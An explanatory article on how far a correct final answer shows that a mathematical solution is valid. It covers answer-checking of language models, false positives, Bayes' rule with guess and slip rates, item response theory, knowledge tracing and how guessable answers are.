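# When a correct final answer is good evidence of a valid solution

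## Correct answers, valid solutions and the gap between them

Final-answer grading means marking work in mathematics and the sciences by comparing the final answer with a reference answer, without reading the reasoning. Schools have long marked short-answer tests this way, and it is now also the usual method for measuring how well language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) solve mathematical problems. Developers also use it to train models, by rewarding responses whose answers match the reference.

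A correct answer can come from sound working, but also from a lucky guess, a remembered result or two errors that cancel, and it gets the same mark in each case. How much evidence the answer gives of sound working depends on the problem, the solver and what the person reading the mark wants to know.

### How final-answer grading works

The method needs a problem with one unambiguous answer and a reference answer to check against. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US high-school contest that researchers often give to language models, suits it very well because every answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

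A program usually does the rest. It extracts the answer from the response, often from a marked box at the end, and checks whether it is equivalent to the reference. This check is difficult because the same number can be written in different ways, such as 1/√2 and √2/2, as Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. The checker in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) first compares the two answers as strings of characters, then tests for mathematical equivalence if they differ. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes two more safeguards used by MathArena, a public platform for testing models on mathematics. If the program cannot parse an answer, it prompts the model to restate it. A second language model also judges each answer, and a person reviews every case where the program and the judge disagree, which happens for fewer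 than 1% of answers.

Checking a final answer takes little work, gives the same verdict on the same response every time, and needs no expert reader. Grading the reasoning takes much more. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues recruited 13 judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, who took four weeks to grade about 5,000 proofs. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of about 120 studies, Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) attribute the dominance of answer-level scoring to its simplicity and reproducibility, and to the difficulty of scaling methods that inspect the steps.

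Grading by final answer limits the problems examiners can set. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that a proof has no final answer to compare. The MathArena team left out contest problems that required a proof or a construction, and rewrote other proof problems so that they ended in an answer. The team also warns that benchmarks tend to drift toward whatever is easiest to grade.

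### Four things a correct answer might show

People who cite a score on such a test may have any of four conclusions in mind:

1. The answer is true.
2. The written solution is valid.
3. The written steps are what produced the answer.
4. The solver has the ability that the examiner wanted to test.

A final answer that matches the reference is correct, provided that the reference is right and the comparison works. That is enough for someone who only needs the number, but someone who wants to reuse the argument on a different problem, or publish it, also needs to know that the solution is valid.

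The third can fail even when the second holds. A student who copies a neighbour's answer and then writes a flawless derivation of it has a true answer and a valid solution, but the answer did not come from the derivation. Something similar may happen in language models that write out long working before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports a 2025 experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, in which researchers replaced a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task.

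The fourth inference goes furthest, since it extends to problems the solver has not yet seen. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute found that models could do very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. "You want the right answer for the right reason," Mitchell told Quanta, "so you can trust these things." The inference can also fail in the other direction, because a capable solver sometimes writes a bad solution.

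The main subject here is the second conclusion, from a correct answer to a valid solution. The other three are named where they are relevant.

### The 16/64 example and the definition of a false positive

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 on top and the 6 underneath, leaving 1/4. The answer is correct, because 16 goes into 64 four times. But the same method turns 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong, because 26/63 is about 0.41 and has no simpler form.

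A little algebra shows what happened. Take a fraction whose numerator has the digits a and b and whose denominator has the digits b and c. Its value is (10a + b)/(10b + c), and crossing out the shared digit leaves a/c. Cross-multiplying, the two are equal exactly when

9ac + bc = 10ab.

For 16/64 both sides come to 60. For 26/63 the left side is 72 and the right side is 120. The pupil's method gives the right result only when this condition holds, and the pupil's working is unrelated to the condition. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation*, on MathWorld, lists the only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which the method works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. There are 360 such fractions that contain no zeros and have a numerator ending in the digit that starts the denominator, so the method works for only one in ninety of them. It fails for 26/63, which differs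 from 26/65 only in its last digit.

A right answer can also make readers less watchful. In a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira. While teaching probability to engineering students, Shapira reached 16/64 and "simplified" it to 1/4, the correct value, by cancelling the 6s. No student commented for more than a minute and a half.

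The pupil's first response is a false positive, meaning a response with a correct final answer and an invalid solution. The term was in use for language models by 2022, when *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) applied it to samples with the correct final answer but incomplete or incorrect reasoning. Wang and colleagues use it in the same sense, as do Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, which lists ways to reach a correct answer by accident and uses the 16/64 cancellation as one example.

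The grader is right to mark the pupil's answer correct, but it would be a mistake to treat that mark as a judgment of the working.

### Hard cases for validity

A valid solution is a written solution whose steps hold and together establish the answer. Both conditions are needed. Every line of a solution can be true even though the lines together don't give sufficient reason for the conclusion. Crossing out digits plainly fails the definition, but much of what solvers write is less clear-cut, and graders have to settle the borderline cases. Dekoninck and colleagues wrote rules for their judges, which are a good test of the definition.

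A solution can reach the correct answer despite a harmless arithmetic slip. Mang and colleagues give the example of a solver who computes x = −5 where the true value is 5, on a question about |x|. The answer, 5, is right, but one step is false, so on a literal reading the solution is invalid. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus, however, had instructions to accept a small computational mistake that is easy to fix, and more generally any solution that would earn at least 5 of 7 points in full competition marking. This is sensible when a reader can correct one line without changing the rest. It is a little less clearly sensible in the |x| case, because the answer is right only thanks to the absolute value, and the same working would have given a wrong answer to a question about x itself.

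Solvers who write more have more chances to make harmless errors. When Mang and colleagues trained a model with rewards for complete derivations, these errors rose from 67 to 118, while more serious faults became rarer. A grader who rejects every solution with a harmless error would penalize solvers for writing fuller solutions.

An omitted routine step is usually not a defect, since every written proof leaves something to the reader. The judges could pass a solution that skipped a step which follows without much reasoning. They had to fail one that called a step trivial when it was not immediately obvious, or that left out heavy algebra, even if it outlined the method. The rule was this strict because the models had been explicitly told not to skip steps, so the judges were to assume that a model which skipped one could not do it. This rule about validity therefore relies on an inference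 about ability, the fourth conclusion above. Graders can also be too strict. An automated grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) sometimes marked proofs down because it demanded excessive justification for tiny steps.

A true but unproved claim is harder to judge. Suppose a solver tests n = 1, 2 and 3, sees that n² + n is even each time, and concludes that it is always even. The conclusion is correct, because n² + n = n(n + 1) and one of any two consecutive integers is even. But the solver has not given this argument, and three cases do not prove a claim about infinitely many. Under the judges' rules, a solution fails if it generalizes from a pattern without proof, but it may cite a theorem without proof if the theorem is well known enough to have a Wikipedia article, since the reader can then look up the missing reasoning.

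An unchecked condition can also make a solution either invalid or merely incomplete, depending on the problem. Suppose the task is to find the sum of all solutions of x² = 2x. A solver divides both sides by x, gets x = 2, and answers 2. The answer is correct, but dividing by x is valid only if x is not zero, and here it lost the solution x = 0. If the problem had stated that x was positive, the same division would have been valid, and the solver would have omitted only a note that x is not zero.

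A sound method is valid even if it differs greatly from the model solution. A solver who checks every one of 200 possible cases has proved the result as surely as one who finds an elegant argument, provided that the list of cases is complete. Graders can easily mark such methods down because they often work from a rubric, a list of steps that earn points, derived from particular solutions. When the MathArena team had a language model draft rubrics for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, some drafts excluded even minor variations of valid approaches, and the team had to revise most of them by hand. Under the grading instructions in *QED-Nano* (2026), if a proof takes a different but valid route, the grader maps its steps to the rubric items that play the same logical role and awards the points.

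Roughly, a solution with a gap or slip is still valid if a competent reader could repair it with a little routine work, but not if the repair would take the idea that the problem was about. Reasonable graders will disagree about some cases between the two.

### How the standard changes the count

The number of false positives depends on where a grader draws this line. Mang and colleagues used a strict standard and sorted 131 false positives by type. In 15 of them the error had no effect on the answer, and in 34 the solver had applied an operation without checking its conditions. A grader who forgave the first group would count 116 false positives, and one who also forgave the second would count 82, or 37% fewer than the original total. Wang and colleagues used a more lenient standard, letting their annotators disregard minor errors that did not affect the final answer.

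The standard for a valid solution sometimes varies within a single study. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the prompt for grading proofs requires every step to be sound and justified, while the prompt for calculation problems allows minor slips if the method is correct and the final answer is right. Sheng and colleagues use a stricter standard. They accept a solution to an inequality problem only if it passes a check of the answer and four separate checks of the steps, which look for reliance on a few small examples, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation errors.

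Researchers usually report a false positive rate, the number of false positives divided by the number of responses with a correct final answer. A stricter standard of validity can add false positives but doesn't change the number of correct answers, so it either raises the rate or leaves it unchanged. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if their graders tolerated the same flaws. Graders who share a standard still disagree sometimes. Under the rules of the Open Proof Corpus, two judges who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, and most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

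### The opposite error

Final-answer grading can also reject good work. Amjad and colleagues show a model's solution to a word problem about two sisters planting flowers. The derivation is sound and arrives at 10/2 = 5 flowers each, but the last line reads "Final Answer: 6". The grader is right to mark 6 wrong, even though almost all of the solution is correct. Rounding can also cause a good solution to be rejected when the reference answer has more decimal places than the response.

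In other cases the answer is correct but the checker fails to recognize it. In examples from *TinyV* (2025), a checker may reject f(x)=2x because the reference has spaces in it, or reject an interval that ends in ∞ because the reference has +∞. Such failures are common. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers and concluded that those built on fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one audit they cite, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct. In another, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

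Gupta and Joshi mostly use "false positive" differently, to mean a wrong answer that the checker accepts, a usage common among people who study checkers. They add that the meaning depends on the target, so a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive when the aim is to reward valid reasoning.

A faulty reference answer makes a grader both reject valid solutions and accept invalid ones. If the answer key lists 15 but the correct answer is 14, the grader will reject every valid solution, because a valid solution establishes 14. Every response it accepts must contain an error.

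## How Bayes' rule weighs a correct answer

If 500 of 1,000 responses to problems of similar difficulty contain valid solutions, a response picked at random has a 50% chance of being valid. If all the valid solutions and a quarter of the invalid ones end in the correct answer, final-answer grading accepts 500 + 125 = 625 responses. Of those 625, 500 are valid, so a correct answer raises the chance that a response is valid to 80%.

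Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief after new evidence, is the general form of this calculation. Let p be the probability, before the grader checks the answer, that the solution is valid. Let β (beta) be the probability that the final answer is correct although the solution is invalid. A correct answer can then arise in two ways:

- The solution is valid, and so the answer is correct. This has probability p.
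- The solution is invalid and the answer is correct anyway. This has probability (1 − p)β.

The total probability of a correct answer is the sum, p + (1 − p)β. The probability that the solution is valid, given that the answer is correct, is the share of this total that comes from valid solutions:

P(valid | correct) = p / (p + (1 − p)β).

The rule is simpler in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before the check, the odds of a valid solution are p/(1 − p). A correct answer multiplies them by 1/β, giving p/((1 − p)β). This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a correct answer is if the solution is valid than if it is invalid. In the example the ratio is 4, so odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1.

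*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024), which is about the opinions of forensic experts, presents the rule as a requirement that the posterior odds (those after the evidence) equal the prior odds (those before it) times the likelihood ratio. Anyone whose numbers don't meet this requirement is breaking the laws of probability, but a person can meet it and still start from absurd prior odds. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the same result for any imperfect check on a proposed answer. Passing the check multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by the rate at which the check accepts correct answers, divided by the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones.

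The weakness of final-answer grading comes entirely from β = g + h, where g is the guess rate and h is the shortcut rate. The guess rate depends mainly on the answer space, and the shortcut rate depends on what other routes lead to the answer.

### Valid solutions that get the wrong mark

The formula assumes that a valid solution is always marked correct, which isn't quite true. The solver may miscopy the result into the last line, as in the flower problem, where the derivation gave 5 but the final line was 6, or the checker may fail to recognize a correct answer. If a valid solution fails in one of these ways with probability s, the slip rate, then the probability that a solution is valid and its answer is accepted is p(1 − s), and the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − s)/β.

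For accepted answers this matters little. If β is 0.05, a slip rate of 0.1 lowers the ratio from 20 to 18. It matters much more for rejected answers. Without slips, a wrong answer proves that the solution is invalid. With them,

P(valid | wrong) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − β)).

For a strong solver with p = 0.9 and the same s and β, this comes to 0.49, so almost half of the responses the grader rejects would contain valid solutions.

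A correct answer is evidence of validity only if the ratio is greater than 1, which means 1 − s must be greater than β. Any sensible test meets this condition easily, but a bad enough checker could fail to meet it.

### Strong evidence and a high final probability

A large likelihood ratio means strong evidence, but the final probability also depends on the prior odds. *From Observations to Hypotheses* describes an HIV test that is 500 times more likely to be positive for an infected person than for a healthy one. If infection and health were equally likely before the test, a positive result would make infection 99.8% probable. For a randomly chosen Italian, whose prior odds of infection are perhaps 1 to 600 or 1 to 700, the same result makes it only 45% or 42% probable. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (2022), a test has a likelihood ratio of 90, but the disease is so rare that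 a person who tests positive is still over 11 times more likely to be well than ill.

The same thing happens with answers to mathematical problems. The table assumes no slips.

| p, before the check | β | Likelihood ratio, 1/β | P(valid given correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.29 |
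| 0.02 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.95 |

Blind guessing alone would give a β of 0.5 on a true-or-false question, 0.25 with four options, and 0.001 when the answer is an integer from 0 to 999. On a problem with a huge answer space, β could still be 0.05 if one invalid solution in twenty reaches the correct answer through a shortcut.

In the two rows with β = 0.05, the check is equally strong, but a correct answer has a 95% chance of coming from a valid solution if the solver solves half the problems, and a 29% chance if it solves one in fifty. Out of 1,000 responses from the weaker solver, 20 are valid, and 49 of the other 980 have the correct answer anyway. The solver therefore scores 6.9%, more than three times the 2% it validly solves, and most of its correct answers are false positives.

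So the same check is less trustworthy on problems that the solver rarely solves. For a 95% chance that a correct answer comes with a valid solution, the final odds must be 19 to 1, so β can be at most p/(1 − p) divided by 19. That limit is about 0.053 when p is 0.5 and about 0.0011, roughly fifty times smaller, when p is 0.02.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* shows a pattern like this on MATH, a benchmark with five levels of difficulty. Based on a reading of a model's correct answers, it estimates false positive rates of under 5%, 10%, under 5%, 15% and 30%, from the easiest level to the hardest. The answers to hard problems may be easier to reach by bad reasoning, but the pattern doesn't require that. If β stayed at 0.05 throughout, a fall in p from 0.49 to 0.10 would be enough to raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 30%.

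### Recovering β from graded solutions

To separate the two explanations, one needs β itself, and this takes graders who read the solutions. Let a be final-answer accuracy, the share of all responses with a correct answer, and let p be the share of all responses with a valid solution. Without slips, a = p + (1 − p)β, and so

β = (a − p)/(1 − p).

The numerator is the share of responses that are false positives, and the denominator is the share that are invalid. If 120 of 200 responses have the correct answer and 100 have valid solutions, then 20 are false positives and 100 are invalid, so β is 20/100, or 0.2.

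If there are no slips, graders can skip the responses with wrong answers, since none of them can be valid. Otherwise, graders also have to read at least a sample of those responses, and the formula becomes β = (a − p(1 − s))/(1 − p). Suppose that 5 of the 100 valid solutions in the example had received the wrong mark. Then 95 of the 120 correct answers came from valid solutions, the other 25 are false positives, and β is 0.25. Ignoring slips underestimates β.

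β is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, because both have the number of false positives on top. The false positive rate divides it by the number of correct answers, and β divides it by the number of invalid solutions. On hard problems the two can be very far apart. If a solver gives 1,000 responses, of which 30 have the correct answer and 20 are valid, the false positive rate is 33% but β is 10/980, or about 0.01. A reader who took 33% for β would conclude that a correct answer was feeble evidence, with a ratio of 3. In fact the ratio is 98, and there are so many false positives because the solver so rarely succeeds.

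Accuracy on its own does not determine β. An accuracy of 60% is consistent with p = 0.6 and β = 0, with p = 0.5 and β = 0.2, or with p = 0.2 and β = 0.5. The chance that a correct answer comes with a valid solution is then 100%, 83% or 33%, respectively. Maris and Bechger (2009) explain this kind of problem with two urns in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball and reports only whether it is red. However many draws there are, the share of red balls is compatible with many different mixtures in the urns. It helps to record which urn each ball came from. In final-answer grading, the color of the ball corresponds to whether the answer is correct, and the urn corresponds to whether the solution is valid. Someone has to read the solution to find out whether it is valid.

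Even then, estimates of β for very good solvers are unreliable. If 95 of 100 responses are valid and 96 have the correct answer, the estimate is 0.2, but it is based on only five invalid solutions.

### Know-or-guess models of multiple-choice tests

Examiners worked on this problem long before language models existed. They usually wanted to infer whether an examinee knew the answer rather than whether a written solution was valid, but the mathematics is the same.

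The oldest approach is the correction for guessing, which Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*. If an examinee either knows the answer or guesses at random among C options, there will be on average C − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one. An examinee with W wrong answers has therefore made roughly W/(C − 1) lucky guesses. Subtracting these from the number of right answers, R, gives the corrected score, R − W/(C − 1). An examinee with 25 right and 12 wrong on five-option questions has presumably guessed 15 times and been lucky 3 times, and so scores 22.

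This correction applies to a whole test. In *The Scoring of Multiple Choice Questionnaires*, Chernoff (1962) asked how much credit one correct answer deserves, and derived the central formula above with β set to one over the number of options. Chernoff's score for a correct answer is the share of the population who knew the answer divided by the share who got it right. We can work out the first share from the second. If 70% answer a four-option question correctly, then 60% knew the answer, since a quarter of the remaining 40% guessed correctly, and a correct answer earns 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. If only 40% answer correctly, then 20% knew the answer, and a correct answer earns 0.5. As in the table, a correct answer counts for less on a question that few people can do.

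Chernoff's simplest model assumes a value for β and calculates p from it. Graders who read solutions can instead measure p and use it to calculate β. Assuming β takes much less work, but the resulting p is only as accurate as the assumption. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the idea that examinees either know or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Frary calls it simplistic and shows how it fails when examinees have partial knowledge. An examinee who can't answer any of 15 four-option questions, but can rule out one wrong option on each, will on average get 5 right and 10 wrong. The correction still leaves this examinee with 1⅔ points, because it assumes a β of 1/4 when the actual β is 1/3. Misinformation lowers β instead, to zero for someone who is sure of a wrong option and chooses it every time.

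Jonsdottir, Jonmundsson and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of the Number of Distractors*, tried the know-or-guess model on data from 271 statistics students, who answered questions with one to seven wrong options. The estimated probability of a correct answer fell from 0.91 with one wrong option to 0.83 with seven. Assuming that students who knew the material were always right, they estimated that 17.3% of students were guessing. The model fits the data only fairly well. With that share of guessers, accuracy should fall by about 0.02 between three wrong options and seven, since a blind guess is already unlikely to succeed with three, but the estimates fell by 0.06. One plausible reason is that extra wrong options also mislead students with partial knowledge, while the model assumes that every student either knows the answer or guesses blindly.

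### The guessing parameter in item response theory

Later models let the data determine the guess rate for each question. The best known is the three-parameter logistic model, which Birnbaum introduced in 1968, as van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, recounts. It makes the probability of a correct answer depend on the examinee's ability θ and on three properties of the question, its difficulty d, its steepness k and its guessing parameter c:

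P(correct) = c + (1 − c)L, where L = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − d))).

L rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases, so an examinee of very low ability still succeeds with probability c. The right-hand side equals L + (1 − L)c, which is the earlier expression for accuracy with L in place of p and c in place of β. Van der Linden reports that estimates of c are typically slightly lower than one over the number of options, the success rate of random guessing. This would make sense if weak examinees sometimes choose an attractive wrong option instead of guessing at random.

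Reading c as a literal guess rate is risky, though, and van der Linden describes the names of these parameters as metaphors. Maris and Bechger show why with two fictional analysts, George and Frederick, who study the same test and find fewer very low scores than a standard model without guessing predicts. George keeps that model and concludes that the weakest students never sat the test. Frederick adds a guessing parameter and concludes that students guess. Both models fit the data perfectly because they imply the same probabilities for every pattern of right and wrong answers, so more answers of the same kind would never show which analyst is right. A different kind of data might, and Maris and Bechger show how a test with a "don't know" option could support Frederick.

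Using a single c for each question also assumes that the tendency to guess on it has the same effect on everyone, which *Some Comments About Guessing* disputes. To account for slips, Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, let the probability of success level off below 1, so that even the most able examinee could make a careless error. The extra parameter improved the fit in only two of four data sets and hardly changed the estimates of ability. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which slips have little effect on the evidence from a correct answer.

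### Guess and slip in tutoring programs

Some tutoring programs apply Bayes' rule after every step a student takes. Corbett, Anderson and colleagues (1994), in *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling*, describe one that taught the programming language Lisp. The program breaks the skill into several hundred rules and keeps a running probability, L, that the student has learned each one. It uses a guess rate G, the chance that a student who hasn't learned the rule takes the correct step anyway, and a slip rate S, the chance that a student who has learned it makes an error. The predicted accuracy is

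P(correct) = L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G.

After a correct step, Bayes' rule replaces L with L(1 − S)/(L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G). The program then raises the result to account for the chance that the student learned the rule during the step. This method, called Bayesian knowledge tracing, has the same structure as the formula with slips, with G as β. In the paper's example screen, the student has a probability of 0.50 on three rules and 0.80 on the one just used. A guess rate of 0.3, a slip rate of 0.1 and a 0.2 chance of learning would produce that difference, because the correct step raises 0.50 to 0.75 and the chance of learning raises 0.75 to 0.80. The program keeps setting exercises until every rule in the section reaches 0.95.

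Researchers have had to restrict G (guess) and S (slip) to keep the model sensible. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching resource, lists three proposals: that G + S be below 1, that G and S each be below 0.5, or that G be below 0.3 and S below 0.1. A correct answer counts as evidence only if the first and loosest condition holds. A 2025 theorem about training models with outcome rewards relies on the same inequality. The third and tightest condition ensures a likelihood ratio above 3.

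The Lisp tutor also gave early evidence of how much these rates vary. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, report that when every rule had the same guess, slip and learning parameters, predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.47 across 158 steps. Letting the parameters differ between rules raised the correlation to 0.85. The gain is large, though some of it was bound to come from fitting more parameters to the same data. Students differ too. Corbett and colleagues note that if some students guess better than others, a model with an average guess rate will overestimate what the better guessers have learned.

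Some students may also have learned rules that worked but weren't the ones the tutor meant to teach. The early exercises used simple lists, and Corbett and Anderson suggest that students could get through some of them with an everyday idea of a list, without grasping that in Lisp a list can contain other lists. Such a student will be right every time, without guessing, until the exercises include nested lists. On the early exercises the student's β is close to 1, so a correct step is almost no evidence that the student understands Lisp lists.

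### Lucky guesses in knowledge-space theory

The designers of another family of programs chose to prevent lucky guesses rather than model them. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) describes the theory behind ALEKS, an online system that millions of students have used. ALEKS represents what a student knows as a set of problem types, such as solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients, and revises the probability of every feasible set after each answer. Beginning algebra can have up to 650 problem types, but the program asks only 25 to 35 questions, so it has to infer most of what it reports from answers to other questions. A lucky guess on one problem type therefore also raises the probability it assigns to the student knowing others.

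Doignon and Falmagne conclude that lucky guesses would make the results "practically useless" in real use, and that assessors should avoid multiple choice. When ALEKS does use multiple choice, it offers so many possible responses that the chance of a lucky guess is negligible. The system has a parameter for careless errors. Eppstein (2008) explains in *Learning Sequences* that lucky guesses are so rare by design that accurate assessment depends much more on handling careless mistakes.

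"Practically useless" seems too strong if the guess rate is known. ALEKS tends to choose questions that the student has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. Without slips or lucky guesses, the answer to such a question carries one bit of information. If the student knows the material with probability 0.5, never slips, and otherwise guesses correctly one time in four, the answer carries about 0.55 bits. A program that allowed for guessing would then need very roughly twice as many questions, which is a large but manageable increase. "Practically useless" is more plausible if the guess rate is unknown or varies a lot from one student to the next.

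### How far to trust p and β

The formula is a theorem, so any error in its result comes from its inputs or from the categories they describe. It treats every solution as either valid or invalid, and both p and β depend on where graders draw that line. Of the earlier 200 responses, 120 had correct answers. Strict graders who find 100 valid solutions get p = 0.5 and β = 0.2. More lenient graders who pass another 10 get p = 0.55 and β = 0.11. Each pair is correct under its own standard, but combining p from one with β from the other gives a result that is correct under neither.

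Averages cause a similar problem. Suppose half of a test is true-or-false questions with β = 0.5, the other half asks for integers and has β = 0.001, and p is 0.1 throughout. The average β is about 0.25, which gives a correct answer a 31% chance of coming with a valid solution. That is right for the test as a whole, but the chance is 18% for a true-or-false question and 99% for an integer question. An average over solvers can mislead in the same way. It is therefore best to estimate β from problems and solvers similar to those in question, although these groups will contain fewer graded solutions.

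The prior probability p has to come from something other than the answer being checked. According to Eppstein, the 2006 version of ALEKS started by treating every feasible state of knowledge as equally likely, although the method could have used a student's age, grades or earlier results. For a language model, the obvious way to estimate p is to have people read and grade a sample of its solutions to similar problems.

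The solver's past score on final answers is not a substitute for reading its solutions to estimate p, because the score includes false positives. The solver who validly solves 2% of problems, with a β of 0.05, has a score of 6.9%. Using 0.069 as p in the formula gives a 60% chance that a correct answer comes with a valid solution, but the true chance is 29%. The error is worst for weak solvers, because false positives make up most of their score.

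How much a poor estimate of p matters depends on β. If β is 0.25, moving p from 0.02 to 0.5 moves the final probability from 0.08 to 0.80, so the conclusion depends mostly on the assumed value of p. If β is 0.001, the same change in p moves the final probability only from 0.95 to 0.999, so an examiner with little idea of p can still draw a fairly firm conclusion.

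## How easily the answer could be guessed

A solver who guesses uniformly at random among N possible answers is right with probability 1/N, which is 1/2 on a yes-or-no question and 1/1,000 on an AIME problem. N is the nominal size of the answer space (the set of answers a solver could give), and 1/N is the simplest estimate of the guess rate g. This probability doesn't depend on what the correct answers are. Even if every answer in an exam were 7, a solver who picked uniformly from 0 to 999 would get one question in a thousand right.

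The estimate has no meaning for symbolic answers, because infinitely many expressions could be the value of a definite integral and there is no way to choose uniformly among them. The guess rate is still above zero, because many textbook integrals equal π/4 and a student who runs out of time and writes π/4 has a real chance of being right.

### Why the number of possible answers misleads

Correct answers cluster around a few values, even in MATH, where an answer can be any number or expression. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ten most common answers in MATH's training set are 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12 and 10. Of the 100 most common, 85 are integers, and the rest are simple fractions, √2 and √3. The 1,000 most common answers include the correct one for 73% of the 128 test problems that the team tried.

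The wording of a question also narrows the range of possible answers. The rank of a matrix with three rows and five columns can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. A remainder after division by 7 has seven possible values, and a solver who knows that the number being divided is a perfect square can narrow these to four (0, 1, 2 and 4) without solving the problem.

The same is true of factual questions. Yona and colleagues also used EntityQuestions, which groups questions by the relation they ask about, such as the position a sports player plays or the name of someone's child. In the training set, the questions about playing positions have only 52 different answers and those about children have 9,608, although both kinds of answer could nominally be any string of letters. When the team compared many guesses from a fixed list with the same number of answers from a language model, the list did better on the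 relations with the fewest different answers and worse on those with the most.

Guessers also favor some answers over others. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports a test of 105 language models on open choices of a single word. When the models could pick any word in English, 372 of their 816 answers (46%) were "serendipity". The next most common was "apple", with 44, and there were only 122 different words in all. Two of these answers drawn at random would match more than a fifth of the time, about as often as if the models chose evenly among four or five words.

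### Defining the guess rate by what the guesser does

The guess rate for a single problem is the probability that the solver would give the correct answer after reading the question but without working on it. For a whole test, it is the average of these probabilities. Both rates depend on how many answers are possible and how likely the solver is to guess each one.

In the simplest case the guesser takes no notice of the question. Let q(a) be the probability that the guesser gives the answer a, and let r(a) be the share of problems for which a is correct. Then

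g = Σ q(a) r(a),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. If q is the same for all N answers, this comes to 1/N whatever r is. Otherwise the guess rate depends on how well the guesser's favorites match the examiner's.

Suppose that 12% of the problems on a long test have the answer 2, 10% have the answer 1 and 8% have the answer 0, and that the answers to the other 70% are spread evenly over the integers from 3 to 999. The last column of the table gives the effective size of the answer space, 1/g, which is the number of equally likely answers that would make guessing equally hard.

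| How the solver guesses | Guess rate g | Effective size, 1/g |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Each answer as often as it is correct | 0.031 | 32 |
| Always 2 | 0.12 | 8 |
| Always 500 | 0.0007 | 1,424 |

The same test has 1,000 possible answers, but its effective answer space ranges from 8 to 1,424, depending on how the solver guesses. A solver who knows which answers the examiner tends to use does best by always choosing the most common one. A solver with a bad hunch does worse than one who guesses uniformly at random, as when a misinformed examinee always picks the same wrong option.

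The census suggests that an examiner can't predict a model's favorites from general statistics, such as how common each word is. "Serendipity" ranked 113th out of the 122 chosen words by frequency in ordinary text. Asked for a vegetable, the models chose "potato" only 4 times in 828 answers, although it is a more common word than "carrot". Across all categories, the favorite answer took an average of 63% of the choices, whereas sampling the same words in proportion to their frequency in text would have given it 12%.

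These were free choices with no correct answer, and models may guess numbers differently. But the results are a good reason to measure a model's guesses rather than assume a distribution. They also show that guesses can cluster without being likely to be correct. If a question had a one-word answer and the models had responded as they did in the census, their guess rate would have been 46% if the answer was "serendipity", 5% if it was "apple" and zero if it was a word that none of them chose.

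### The floor set by shortcuts

Lowering the guess rate lowers β only so far, because a solver can also reach the correct answer by a shortcut. Suppose that a solver without a valid solution finds the answer by a shortcut with probability h, and otherwise guesses, succeeding with probability g. Then

β = h + (1 − h)g = g + h − gh.

The last term avoids double-counting cases where a shortcut and a guess would both have succeeded. If either rate is small, this term is small too, and β is close to g + h. The formula probably overstates β for most solvers, since a solver whose shortcut fails will often write down the resulting wrong number instead of guessing.

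In the next table, h is still 0.05 and every answer is equally likely, so g is 1/N. The last column is for a solver who validly solves one problem in ten.

| Possible answers, N | g | β | Likelihood ratio, 1/β | P(valid given correct), p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.098 | 10.3 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 19.6 | 0.69 |
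| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.050 | 20.0 | 0.69 |

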